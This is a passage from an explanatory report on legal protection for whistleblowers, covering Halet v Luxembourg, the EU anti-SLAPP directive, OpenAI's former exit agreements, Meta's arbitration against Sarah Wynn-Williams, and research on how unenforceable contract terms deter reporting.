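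The Grand Chamber then rejected the Luxembourg judges' view that Halet's disclosure came too late to add anything, because public debates continue and people sometimes have to raise the alarm several times before anyone acts. The appeal court had also held it against Halet that he chose the returns because the companies were famous, but the Grand Chamber thought the companies' fame made the returns more useful. Few people can follow a complicated corporate structure designed to reduce tax, but anyone who pays tax can understand a tax return, especially that of a company they know.

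Under the earlier cases, judges weighed the harm to the employer. The Court now required them to count harm to other people and to the public as well. In Halet's case this included harm to the reputations of PwC's clients, to the public interest in preventing theft, and to the trust that professional secrecy protects. PwC's own reputation had suffered, but the Court saw no sign of lasting damage. The firm's turnover and workforce had grown after a difficult year.

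The Court criticised the appeal court for undervaluing the information and for considering only the harm to PwC, which the appeal court had described in general terms. The Court then weighed the interests itself and found that the value of the disclosure outweighed all the harm.

### Why the size of the fine mattered so little

The offences carried a fine of €251 to €5,000 and up to five years in prison. The chamber that ruled against Halet in 2021 called his fine relatively mild and thought it would not really deter him or other employees from speaking out.

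The Grand Chamber held that the conviction itself mattered more than the size of the penalty. It also considered the fine together with the other consequences for Halet, who had lost his job and then been prosecuted amid wide press coverage. The Court had found in earlier cases that such coverage increases the chilling effect. An employee elsewhere who reads about the trial learns that a man with genuine documents and honest motives got a criminal record, and whether he paid €1,000 or €5,000 will hardly affect that employee's decision about whether to disclose.

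According to the Court, undue restrictions risk "obstructing or paralysing" future disclosures, which would deprive the public of information it has a right to receive. The appeal court had not considered this effect. The Court's reasoning was legal, and the judges cited no figures on how many people such convictions deter from speaking out.

The Court accepted that a leak can legitimately be punished as a crime, depending on what the person reveals and what kind of secret it is. In an earlier Polish case, it had even accepted that a combination of penalties had no chilling effect. The Court held that Halet's fine was disproportionate largely because it had already found that his disclosure did more good than harm. If it had found the opposite, it might well have upheld the €1,000 fine.

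### The dissenters' objection

Four of the five dissenting judges wrote a joint opinion. Their best argument is that the Court's third kind of information is too vague. People can usually tell whether conduct is illegal, but they have more trouble judging whether lawful conduct is reprehensible, and almost anything can provoke a public debate, including a leader's health or a politician's bank balance. Doctors and bank employees have a legal duty to keep such information secret. The dissenters would let a journalist publish it in some circumstances but still punish the professional who leaked it.

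They also thought the Court did not need to go so far, because Halet had revealed conduct that was at least reprehensible. The fifth dissenter, Judge Kjølbro, objected to the third category as well.

The majority partly answered the dissenters by requiring judges to take account of the interest that a secret protects, and by holding that public curiosity alone never justifies a breach. A nurse who leaked a minister's medical file would therefore have a much weaker case than Halet. But the dissenters were right that the test's outcome is hard to predict. The majority added several kinds of harm to those a court must weigh and still ruled for Halet, and it explained its final weighing in a single paragraph. That paragraph gives little guidance to an insider deciding whether to speak, and uncertainty about the law can also deter people.

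### What the ruling adds to the Directive

Article 10 can go further than the Directive and protect someone who reveals lawful conduct. It can also protect some people who go straight to the press without meeting the Directive's conditions for doing so. But a court applying Article 10 will also examine the whistleblower's motives and weigh the harm they caused.

The difference would matter to a hypothetical engineer in Munich who works for the German subsidiary of an American AI developer. Tests show that a newly released model gives usable instructions for attacking a water company's control systems in 8 of 100 attempts. Managers have assessed the risk and added a filter that she considers weak. She gives the test results to a newspaper, and the company dismisses her and sues for damages. If the company's handling of the risk broke no law, Germany's whistleblower act probably does not help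 her, so she relies on Article 10.

Her choice of channel is harder to defend than Halet's. He could not have persuaded PwC to give up its main business, and the tax authority had approved the deals. An AI developer can improve a filter without giving up its business, and the AI Office accepts reports of dangers that break no rule. A judge would probably ask why she had not gone to her managers or the AI Office. She would have an answer if she had warned her managers and they had refused to act.

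To satisfy the Court on authenticity, she should make sure that the results are complete and concern the version on sale. Her good faith could be challenged if she had just accepted a job with a competitor or quarrelled with her manager about a bonus.

The public interest in her disclosure is strong. In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the Court gave great weight to a disclosure about staff shortages in elderly care because the people receiving care were vulnerable. A threat to the water supply could affect a whole city. The company could reply that its experts disagree about the filter, and that disagreement would make its conduct harder to call reprehensible. Earlier press reports about dangerous models would not defeat her case. The public can understand a rate of 8 in 100 as easily as the tax returns Halet disclosed.

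The harm depends mainly on what she hands over. If the newspaper prints the prompts that produced the instructions, she will have helped create the danger she wanted to prevent. If she reveals only the success rate and the type of attack, most of the harm is to the company's sales and reputation. The Court regards dismissal without notice as the heaviest sanction in employment law, and a large award of damages would add to the penalty.

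She would have a good case if she had first warned her managers and had withheld the prompts, but she would probably lose if she had done neither.

### A remedy against states, years later

The Convention binds only states. Halet could bring a case against Luxembourg because its courts had convicted him, but the engineer cannot bring one against her employer. She would first have to lose in the German courts and then argue in Strasbourg that Germany had failed to protect her freedom of expression. She could make that argument because the Court accepts that states must sometimes protect this freedom even against private employers.

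Halet won more than ten years after he handed over the documents and eight years after he lost his job. *Halet v Luxembourg* (Kafteranis and Andreadakis, 2023) welcomed the judgment as a victory for whistleblowers. The financial award was modest, with €15,000 in damages and €40,000 of the €77,309 he had claimed for costs. Guja had to return to Strasbourg after his victory, and in 2018 the Court found that Moldova had again violated his rights by retaliating against him.

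The six criteria remain in use. A European Court of Human Rights guide cites a 2024 judgment against Armenia that refers to them. But the United States is not a party to the Convention, so a researcher in San Francisco cannot rely on *Halet* in a California court.

### The directive against abusive lawsuits

A civil suit can use up a whistleblower's savings long before a judge considers freedom of expression. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* (2024) is meant to reduce that danger in strategic lawsuits against public participation, or SLAPPs, which claimants bring mainly to silence someone on a matter of public interest. Its recitals name whistleblowers among the people it should protect. The Whistleblower Directive gives them a defence to some claims, and the anti-SLAPP directive adds ways to end a bad case sooner and recover the cost.

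Suppose Germany has put the anti-SLAPP directive into its law, and the American parent company sues the Munich engineer there for €20 million. She can ask the court to make the company provide security for her legal costs. She can also ask it to dismiss the claim early as manifestly unfounded, and the company must then substantiate the claim. The court must deal with both requests quickly. If it finds the suit abusive, it can order the company to pay her full legal costs, unless they are excessive, and impose a penalty. The company cannot avoid these orders by withdrawing its claim late in the case. The court may also allow a trade union or campaign group to support her.

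These tools do little against a valid claim, because the directive treats a suit as abusive only if the claim is at least partly unfounded. A whistleblower who meets the conditions of the Whistleblower Directive can argue that the claim against them has no basis, which helps show that the suit is abusive. The Munich engineer revealed lawful conduct, so the company may have a valid claim for breach of confidence unless a court accepts another defence. She could still object to the amount, since a suit can be abusive when the claimant has suffered a minor wrong but demands a manifestly excessive sum.

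The directive covers only civil and commercial cases with a cross-border element. A case has that element unless both parties are based in the same member state as the court and everything else relevant is there too. The American parent's suit would therefore qualify, but a suit by the German subsidiary might not. The directive excludes criminal cases and arbitration. Halet lived in France and his employer was in Luxembourg, so a civil suit against him would have had a cross-border element, but the directive would not have prevented his prosecution.

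It does offer some protection against lawsuits in American courts. If the parent company sues the engineer in California and wins, a German court must refuse to enforce the judgment if it considers the case manifestly unfounded or abusive under German law. She can also sue the company in Germany for the damage and costs of an abusive foreign case. But a German court cannot protect property she holds in the United States, which may include her shares in the parent company. These rules do not protect a researcher who lives in California.

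Member states had until 7 May 2026 to put the Anti-SLAPP Directive into national law. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (Van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) covers the 26 states bound by the directive. Van Houtert and Pasqua's working group found national measures in force in only six of them, according to Mysterium VPN's *The EU Built the Shield That Most States Couldn't Be Bothered*. In July the European Commission opened proceedings against 14 states that had not reported complete measures; EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026) lists them.

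| Position in mid-2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Measures in force at the May deadline | France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Commission proceedings opened in July | Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain |
| On neither list | Belgium, Croatia, Cyprus, Estonia, Finland, Poland |
| Not bound by the directive | Denmark |

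A state with a law in force may not have done everything required. Articolo21's *L'Efj rinnova l'appello al recepimento della Direttiva anti Slapp* (2026) reports that a monitoring project rated France and Malta as only partly compliant. Granchet's *Transposition de la directive anti-SLAPP en droit français* (2026) describes how France acted by government decree a week before the deadline, which disappointed free-speech advocates. Italy's law mainly authorises the government to write the rules, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069*.

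States may extend the safeguards to purely domestic suits, but Articolo21 says only a few have done so. Unless Germany does the same, a developer could try to avoid the new rules by having its German subsidiary sue the engineer in Munich.

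## Penalties written into contracts: OpenAI's exit agreements and Meta's claim against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Some contracts set out in advance what employees will lose if they criticise the company after leaving. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened to take back shares that departing staff had already earned. Meta is claiming $50,000 from Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, for each time she allegedly broke a promise not to disparage the company.

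### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

OpenAI's separation letter required departing employees with vested equity to sign a release within 60 days to keep that equity. The accompanying agreement banned them from ever criticising OpenAI and from admitting that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted by the blogger Willison, reported that people could lose all their vested equity by refusing to sign or by later breaking the agreement. Since 2017, OpenAI had apparently threatened those who refused, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

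The secrecy rule made the other terms more effective. Former staff could not warn their old colleagues or people considering a job at OpenAI about the agreement. Legislators did not know the agreement existed, so they had no reason to ask about it.

Companies often pay departing staff for a promise not to criticise them, but OpenAI offered only to let them keep vested shares they already owned. Technology workers commonly accept a lower starting salary in return for shares that may be worth millions later, so taking back vested shares is much like taking back wages. Business Insider reports that Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, called the threat to take back the shares "egregious and unusual".

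The amount at stake could also grow after the employee left. Someone who left with vested equity worth $1 million would have $3 million to lose if the company's value tripled, and the ban on criticism would still apply. OpenAI's shares had no public market, so former staff could not simply sell everything and then criticize the company.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting. He announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, but did not mention the exit agreement. On 11 May he wrote in a comment there that he had refused to sign it, and that the equity he had given up was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. The press estimated that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million.

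He said he wanted to be free to criticise the company in future, although he was not yet sure what he would want to say. Refusing the exit agreement preserved his right to express opinions about OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from publishing its secrets.

Vox published its investigation on 17 May. According to AIWI, OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded in a public post the next day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it.

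Vox then published documents that cast doubt on the last point. They included incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023 and signed by Altman, for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Altman therefore had the chance to read the terms, though he may not have read them, since chief executives sign many long documents that their lawyers have prepared.

OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, and released former employees from existing clauses unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them. AIWI knows of five people who have said publicly that OpenAI released them. It also cites a LessWrong post's estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. This gap doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, because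 people it released have no duty to say so publicly.

None of this contradicts OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled any vested equity. It may never have needed to, because everyone before Kokotajlo had signed, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom AIWI quotes.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo helped organise it, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous process for reporting concerns. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes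 have failed.

The last demand requires the most of an employer. The Whistleblower Directive also lets people go to the press when an authority has failed to act, but it sets deadlines, and a court decides whether the conditions were met. The effect of the letter's version would depend largely on who decides that the earlier processes have failed. A company might reasonably fear that staff would publish a trade secret because they disagreed with the answer they received.

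Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four employed there at the time all signed anonymously. The only current employee of any company who signed by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who still works there and leads a research team. Two of the former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic, so signing did not keep them out of the industry.

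OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its "Integrity Line", a phone and online service that had let staff raise concerns anonymously since April 2024. Google did not respond to the press. Ziegler told CNN that outsiders found it very hard to tell how seriously OpenAI took its commitments, given the commercial pressure to move quickly.

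That August, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, urged California's leaders to pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. They wrote that OpenAI had demanded they sign away their right ever to criticise it. They also accused the company of releasing GPT-4 in India against its own safety procedures. An employee still bound by the old exit agreement would have risked losing their shares by making that accusation in public. SB 1047 protected disclosures only to government officials, so it was narrower than the fourth demand in the June letter.

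### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, OpenAI insiders complained to the SEC that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower law. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding reports to the agency, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. According to Transformer, the insiders were concerned that staff appeared to need the company's permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI insisted it had never tried to prevent such reports.

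Five senators wrote to Altman that month, asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that penalised people for raising concerns. In August Senator Chuck Grassley asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. The number of requests would have shown whether staff understood the agreements the way the complaint described.

The SEC has not said publicly whether it acted on the complaint, so it remains unclear whether the agreements broke the rule and whether the company has changed every document that might have broken it.

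### What the companies' policies now promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, saying it had long had one, and expanded it in January 2026. In the policy, OpenAI prohibits retaliation and tells employees that they may report to government agencies, including the SEC. An employee who had read only the company's secrecy agreements might well not have known this.

AIWI's preliminary review found that the protection against retaliation may be a voluntary promise that employees cannot enforce, and that the policy does not make clear how independent investigators are of the company's lawyers, personnel department and executives. Shortly before the January revision, Transformer criticised the policy for lacking detail and for routing reports through the legal team, which would also defend the company if the matter went to court.

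The legal team's role could keep evidence from a whistleblower. Suppose an engineer reports that managers ignored a failed security test, and the company's lawyers interview the managers. If the company later dismisses the engineer, it may argue that lawyer-client confidentiality prevents her from using the interview notes. AIWI notes that OpenAI gives no assurance against this.

Employers have a fair reason to involve lawyers, because a report may accuse a named person of a crime, and a badly run investigation can harm that person or destroy evidence. The conflict would be smaller if outside lawyers or independent directors handled reports about executives.

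Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too. After LessWrong users discussed them in July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote there that the company had been removing them from its standard severance agreements since 1 June. He said that people who had signed such terms were free to say so and that Anthropic would not enforce them. According to AIWI, by January 2026 Anthropic had shared details of its whistleblowing policy and committed to publishing it in full.

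Outsiders disagree about whether OpenAI or Anthropic does better, partly because they measure different things. The Information said in a headline that OpenAI's revised policy had put it ahead of Anthropic. The January 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index scored companies on whether they had made clear that their secrecy and non-disparagement agreements do not restrict whistleblowing about safety. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 and was the only company to say so explicitly. OpenAI and Google scored 7. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection, though their contracts may contain it.

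A published policy lets staff see their options before they need them, but it doesn't show that the process works. Karl Koch of AIWI has therefore asked companies to publish how many reports they receive and how they resolve them. OpenAI had not committed to doing so when he spoke to Transformer. One AI company, which he declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies.

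A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. Lawfare, a legal website quoted by AIWI, observed that OpenAI's reversal left other developers free to propose similar agreements. The Information reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic openly supported California's SB 53.

### What Sarah Wynn-Williams signed

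Sarah Wynn-Williams worked on public policy at Facebook from 2011, later as a director, until the company dismissed her in August 2017. Two weeks later she signed a severance agreement that prohibited "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company. The agreement required disputes to go to arbitration, where an arbitrator decides the case in private instead of a judge.

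Unlike OpenAI's departing staff, Wynn-Williams received money for signing. Meta's lawyers told a court that she had accepted a $780,000 payout, according to *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026). A company can fairly object when someone freely sells the right to criticise it and then publishes the criticism anyway. Meta also promised not to disparage Wynn-Williams.

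Wynn-Williams disputes that she signed freely. According to her complaint, as summarised by the advertising news site PPC Land, she had to sign to get severance pay and health cover, and to seek repayment of more than $300,000 in business expenses. She had nearly died from complications of childbirth the year before. The complaint says that Meta repaid only $18,370 of the expenses and therefore broke the agreement first. When she lost her job, she also forfeited 13,167 unvested share units, which would now be worth about $8 million.

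The agreement barred Wynn-Williams from receiving money from any claim that a government agency brought on her behalf. Her lawyers call this term illegal in Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Such a term could discourage employees from reporting to an agency that pays rewards, even though they remain free to do so. Wynn-Williams still filed a complaint with the SEC in April 2024.

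### Meta's arbitration

Wynn-Williams's memoir, *Careless People*, came out in March 2025. In it she alleges that executives sexually harassed her, that Facebook sought favour with Chinese officials and that it aimed advertisements at vulnerable teenage girls. Meta says the book is false and that the company fired her for poor performance and "toxic behavior". Several former colleagues have disputed her account.

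On 6 March, before the book went on sale, Meta's lawyers wrote to the publisher threatening a defamation claim. The next day the company instead began arbitration against Wynn-Williams over the non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement. To win a defamation case, Meta would have to address whether her statements were true, whereas a breach of the agreement requires only that they were disparaging, critical or detrimental.

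An emergency arbitrator heard Meta's application on 11 March. Wynn-Williams was absent, and her lawyers say Meta had sent the notice to an email address it had reason to know she no longer used. The arbitrator found that Meta was likely to win its contract claim and would suffer irreparable loss without urgent relief, according to TheWrap's *Meta Moves to Block Whistleblower From Promoting Memoir Alleging Sexual Harassment*. The arbitrator ordered her to stop criticising Meta, stop promoting the book and retract her earlier critical comments.

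Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the ruling affirmed that the "false and defamatory book should never have been published", but the order did not refer to the claims in the book, as the publisher pointed out in Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book*. Stone also complained that Wynn-Williams had concealed the project and avoided the industry's usual fact-checking, while the publisher said it had vetted the book thoroughly. The publisher had not signed the severance agreement, so it could continue to sell the book, which became a number one bestseller.

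### What she could tell legislators

Members of the US Congress, the British Parliament and the European Parliament asked to speak to Wynn-Williams. On 31 March 2025 the emergency arbitrator refused to lift the order and indicated that she could not hold informal discussions with legislators in the United States or Europe. He reasoned that nothing would stop the legislators or their aides from repeating her allegations in public.

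Nine days later she testified at a formal hearing of a Senate subcommittee. The sanctions Meta has since requested concern her appearances at public events, not that testimony. She also filed a complaint with the Department of Justice in March 2025. In practice, she could still make official reports and testify, but she could not have the private conversations that usually come before a hearing.

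This restriction could weaken the testimony. Legislators' staff normally talk to a witness beforehand to find out what she knows and which documents would support it. If she cannot talk to them, legislators may ask the wrong questions. Her British publisher, Pan Macmillan, describes a broader restriction in *Careless People author Sarah Wynn Williams sues Meta*, saying that the order barred her from any engagement with the UK Parliament.

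Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, has accused Meta of gagging Wynn-Williams in retaliation for her testimony. *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (2026) includes his letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The dates only partly support his accusation, because Meta began the arbitration a month before she testified but requested sanctions after her testimony.

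### What $50,000 a breach could cost

The $50,000 is liquidated damages, a sum that the contract fixes in advance, and Meta is claiming it for each alleged breach of the non-disparagement clause. Meta has separately asked for $1,500 for each alleged breach of the arbitrator's order, along with its legal fees and Wynn-Williams's income from the events concerned. The $50,000 comes from the severance agreement, although Slashdot quoted Louise Haigh, a British member of Parliament, describing it as a fine for breaching the order.

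An author under such a clause might give 12 talks and 8 interviews on a modest book tour and make five critical remarks at each. She would owe $1 million if each appearance counted as one breach, or $5 million if each remark did. The sixteenth breach would bring the total to $800,000, more than Wynn-Williams's entire payout. If each remark counted, the author would reach that total with her first critical remark at the fourth event.

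Wynn-Williams cannot budget for the risk because she does not know how an arbitrator would count breaches, including whether answering the same question in two cities is one breach or two. She says she has turned down more than 200 invitations to speak about or promote the book. A single breach at each of 200 events would have come to $10 million, before any sanctions.

Meta said in September 2025 that Wynn-Williams had entered into the agreement voluntarily and had not had to pay anything under it. Her lawyers say the company is seeking "untold millions" that she does not have, according to Courthouse News. These statements are compatible because the arbitration is still under way.

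### From criticism to silence

Wynn-Williams continued to speak in public about AI and digital warfare, and told organisers in advance that she could not discuss Meta or her book. In March 2026 Meta accused her of "flagrant violations" at events in Britain, partly because other people there had mentioned or sold the book. In April the arbitrator now handling the case warned her that she would probably breach the order if she attended an event where she should know the book would be on sale and her presence was likely to encourage sales.

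At the Hay Festival in Wales that May, she got the organisers to agree not to sell the book, then sat through a panel discussion without speaking. Meta asked for further sanctions, citing press reports that sales had risen after the event, and wanted her to disclose her future public appearances. Meta's position has some logic, because an author could get around a ban on promotion by sitting beside people who praise her book while she collects the royalties. But Meta's interpretation left her unable to tell which public appearances were safe, and her lawyers say the arbitrator declined to give specific guidance about the festival.

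Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a federal court in California in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that she asked the judge to lift the order, and that Meta said she had broken the agreement and written an inaccurate book. Her lawyers argued that the order violated her freedom of speech and that federal law let her keep a dispute involving sexual harassment out of arbitration. They also cited Meta's statements that it would not force such claims into arbitration or use non-disparagement clauses to hide unlawful conduct at work.

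*Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge ruled against Wynn-Williams on 4 September, finding that she had waived her challenge by participating fully in the arbitration for more than a year before suing. She had spent part of that time asking the arbitrators to lift the order. A former employee who first tries to resolve such a dispute in arbitration may therefore lose the chance to take it to a judge.

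The ruling does not settle whether the clause is lawful. When the book appeared, legal experts told KQED that several federal and state laws protected it. Wynn-Williams's lawyers also cite a 2024 decision in which the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, struck down a milder non-disparagement clause in another Meta separation agreement.

The arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October 2026. On 4 December, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) still described Wynn-Williams as under the order. The article quotes an essay she had published in the Guardian a week earlier, in which she wrote that she rehearsed sentences before saying them, often stopped herself from speaking, was scared, and might end up bankrupt.

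### OpenAI's subpoenas to small non-profits

A company can also use a lawsuit to find out whom its former employees have been talking to. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, with a subpoena (a legally binding demand for documents) from OpenAI. Encode had three full-time staff at the time. It had filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his litigation with OpenAI over the company's plan to restructure.

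*A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53 while legislators were still debating the bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, also received a subpoena. He said it amounted to a demand for a list of everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former employees.

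OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with its commercial competitors. He said that subpoenas are standard in litigation and that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in whether Musk, who is suing it, is paying its critics. Both groups denied that he funded them, and Johnston said he would gladly have answered that question on its own. Requesting the names of former employees goes much further than asking who the donors are.

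Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas, saying first that doing so might put his whole career at risk. Encode refused to hand over any documents and had heard nothing more from OpenAI by October 2025.

An insider who confides in such a group may have less protection than one who reports to an authority. The Directive's duty to keep a whistleblower's identity secret applies to official reporting channels and does not clearly cover a campaign group. An American court deciding on a subpoena would not have to apply that duty. Insiders can reduce the risk by speaking to a lawyer first, since those conversations usually have stronger protection.

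### What Article 24 would change

If the Dublin engineer who found the misused medical conversations had signed all of these terms under an Irish contract, Article 24 of the Directive would protect her rights as a whistleblower but would not cancel the whole agreement. The same clause might therefore be unenforceable against her report to the privacy regulator but enforceable against an interview she gave the following week.

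| Term | If her report or disclosure meets the Directive's conditions | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of vested equity | The company cannot take her shares because of it | Shares at risk for other criticism |
| Lifelong ban on criticism | The ban cannot stop her from making it | Opinions about managers, strategy or lawful risks |
| Secrecy about the agreement | She can include the agreement if it is necessary to reveal the breach | Telling the press only that the agreement exists |
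| $50,000 for each breach | She owes nothing for it | Each critical remark outside those conditions |
| Compulsory arbitration | She can take a retaliation claim to court | Arbitration over her other remarks |

The rights in the middle column depend on national law. In the right column's cases, a court might still strike down a term or reduce a penalty under national contract law, or find that freedom of expression protects her, but she could not count on either in advance.

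The Directive would leave much of *Careless People* unprotected. The areas of EU law it covers do not include sexual harassment or a company's dealings with Chinese officials. The passages about advertising to teenagers might be covered under consumer protection or privacy, but an author who went straight to a publisher would have to meet the strict conditions for a public disclosure. The same conditions could apply to an informal conversation with a member of the European Parliament. Wynn-Williams would be unlikely to benefit from the Directive in any case, because she lives in London and signed an agreement with an American company.

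Kokotajlo would have been in a similar position under EU law. When he first wrote about the exit agreement, he revealed a harsh contract but did not report a breach of a listed law. A month later he gave his opinion, saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. An employee who had signed the agreement and then said the same could have had trouble relying on Article 24 to keep their shares.

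## Do threats that would fail in court still silence people?

A threat like the one in OpenAI's exit agreements may silence employees even if the company never carries it out or finds out whether a court would allow it. Many employees don't know when a clause is void, and some who do can't afford to prove it in court.

### One employee's calculation

Suppose an engineer has left a frontier developer with $1 million of vested equity. Her exit agreement includes a clause revoking the equity if she criticises the company. She wants to tell a regulator about a skipped safety test. No court would enforce the clause against such a report, but she isn't a lawyer and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that one would. She also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the company will sue her, and estimates that her legal costs would then be $200,000.

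Her expected cost is the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by what she would lose in one on average:

0.2 × ($200,000 + 0.3 × $1,000,000) = $100,000

She also thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her report will change anything. If she would give up $500,000 to be certain of that change, the report is worth 0.1 × $500,000 = $50,000 to her, so she stays silent. Without the clause, she would have no such lawsuit to fear and would report.

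These figures are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change from the starting case | Expected cost | Value of reporting | Does she report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $50,000 | No |
| She learns that no court would enforce the clause | $40,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Her equity is worth only $100,000 | $46,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| She gets free legal help | $60,000 | $50,000 | No |
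| Anonymity cuts the chance of a lawsuit to 5 per cent | $25,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| The chance that her report changes something rises to 25 per cent | $100,000 | $125,000 | Yes |
| She would get $1 million if the report succeeded | $100,000 | $150,000 | Yes |

Knowing the law is not always enough to make someone speak. If she knew the clause was void but thought the chance of a lawsuit was 30 per cent, her expected legal costs would be $60,000 and she would still say nothing. Free legal help would remove those costs, and she would speak. It doesn't change her mind in the starting case, because she still fears losing her shares.

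Anonymity can make a report less effective, since a regulator may struggle to investigate without questioning the whistleblower. If anonymity cut the chance of success from 10 to 4 per cent, the report would be worth only $20,000 to her, less than the remaining risk. A secure inbox like the AI Office's reduces this problem.

A reward helps only if she thinks the report might succeed. If the chance of success were 10 per cent, she would need a reward of more than $500,000. If it were 5 per cent, she would need more than $1.5 million. The SEC pays 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects, so it would have to collect at least $1.7 million to pay her $500,000.

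The calculation leaves out the risk to her career, her friendships and any visa. It also treats a 6 per cent chance of losing $1 million as no worse than a certain loss of $60,000. Someone with most of their savings in those shares would probably pay more than $60,000 to avoid that risk, so the deterrent may be stronger than the calculation suggests.

### What employees believe about their contracts

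The best evidence of mistaken beliefs comes from noncompete clauses, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor. Some American states refuse to enforce these clauses, but employers there use them anyway. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tend to think even clearly unenforceable noncompetes are binding. State law made very little difference to what employees believed. According to a review of the research on the legal site Jotwell, about 70 per cent of employees in states that don't enforce noncompetes wrongly believed they were enforceable, compared with about 75 per cent who correctly believed so in states that do.

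Correcting employees' mistaken beliefs about enforceability helps, but only partly. When Prescott and Starr told employees whether their own noncompete clause was enforceable, the information changed their beliefs and plans, but an unenforceable clause still seemed to affect their decisions about new jobs.

*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) found that, among 11,500 people, those with noncompetes changed jobs less often, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. This is only a correlation, and employers that use noncompetes may differ from others in ways that also affect how long people stay.

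In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr ran an experiment with two finance firms, randomly varying the terms of about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. Removing the noncompete increased moves between competing employers by 36 to 52 per cent. Many of the workers seemed unaware of the clause until the firm contacted them after the job ended. If secrecy agreements work in the same way, a lawyer's letter may silence more people than the clause they signed years earlier. But the size of the effect on whistleblowing may be quite different, because changing jobs often brings higher pay and whistleblowing seldom does.

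### What the Government Accountability Office heard

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied secrecy agreements more directly in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). The report draws on documents and interviews from four federal agencies and six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers, including Whistleblower Aid and the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. The agencies were the SEC, the tax authority, the workplace safety agency OSHA and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition.

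At least four of the six organisations said that unclear or overly broad agreements can deter people from reporting. They thought that courts would probably not enforce the broadest agreements but that employees may not understand this. Two mentioned the cost of hiring a lawyer to find out what an agreement allows. One said that some potential whistleblowers fear being shut out of their field more than retaliation from their current employer.

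FTC officials had seen people refuse to cooperate with the agency, or limit what they told it, because of a non-disclosure agreement. Other agreements required people to tell the company about any contact with law enforcement, and some would speak to the FTC only after doing so, which gave the company time to prepare its answers. This is the strongest evidence in the study because it concerns people who held back, but GAO does not say how many there were.

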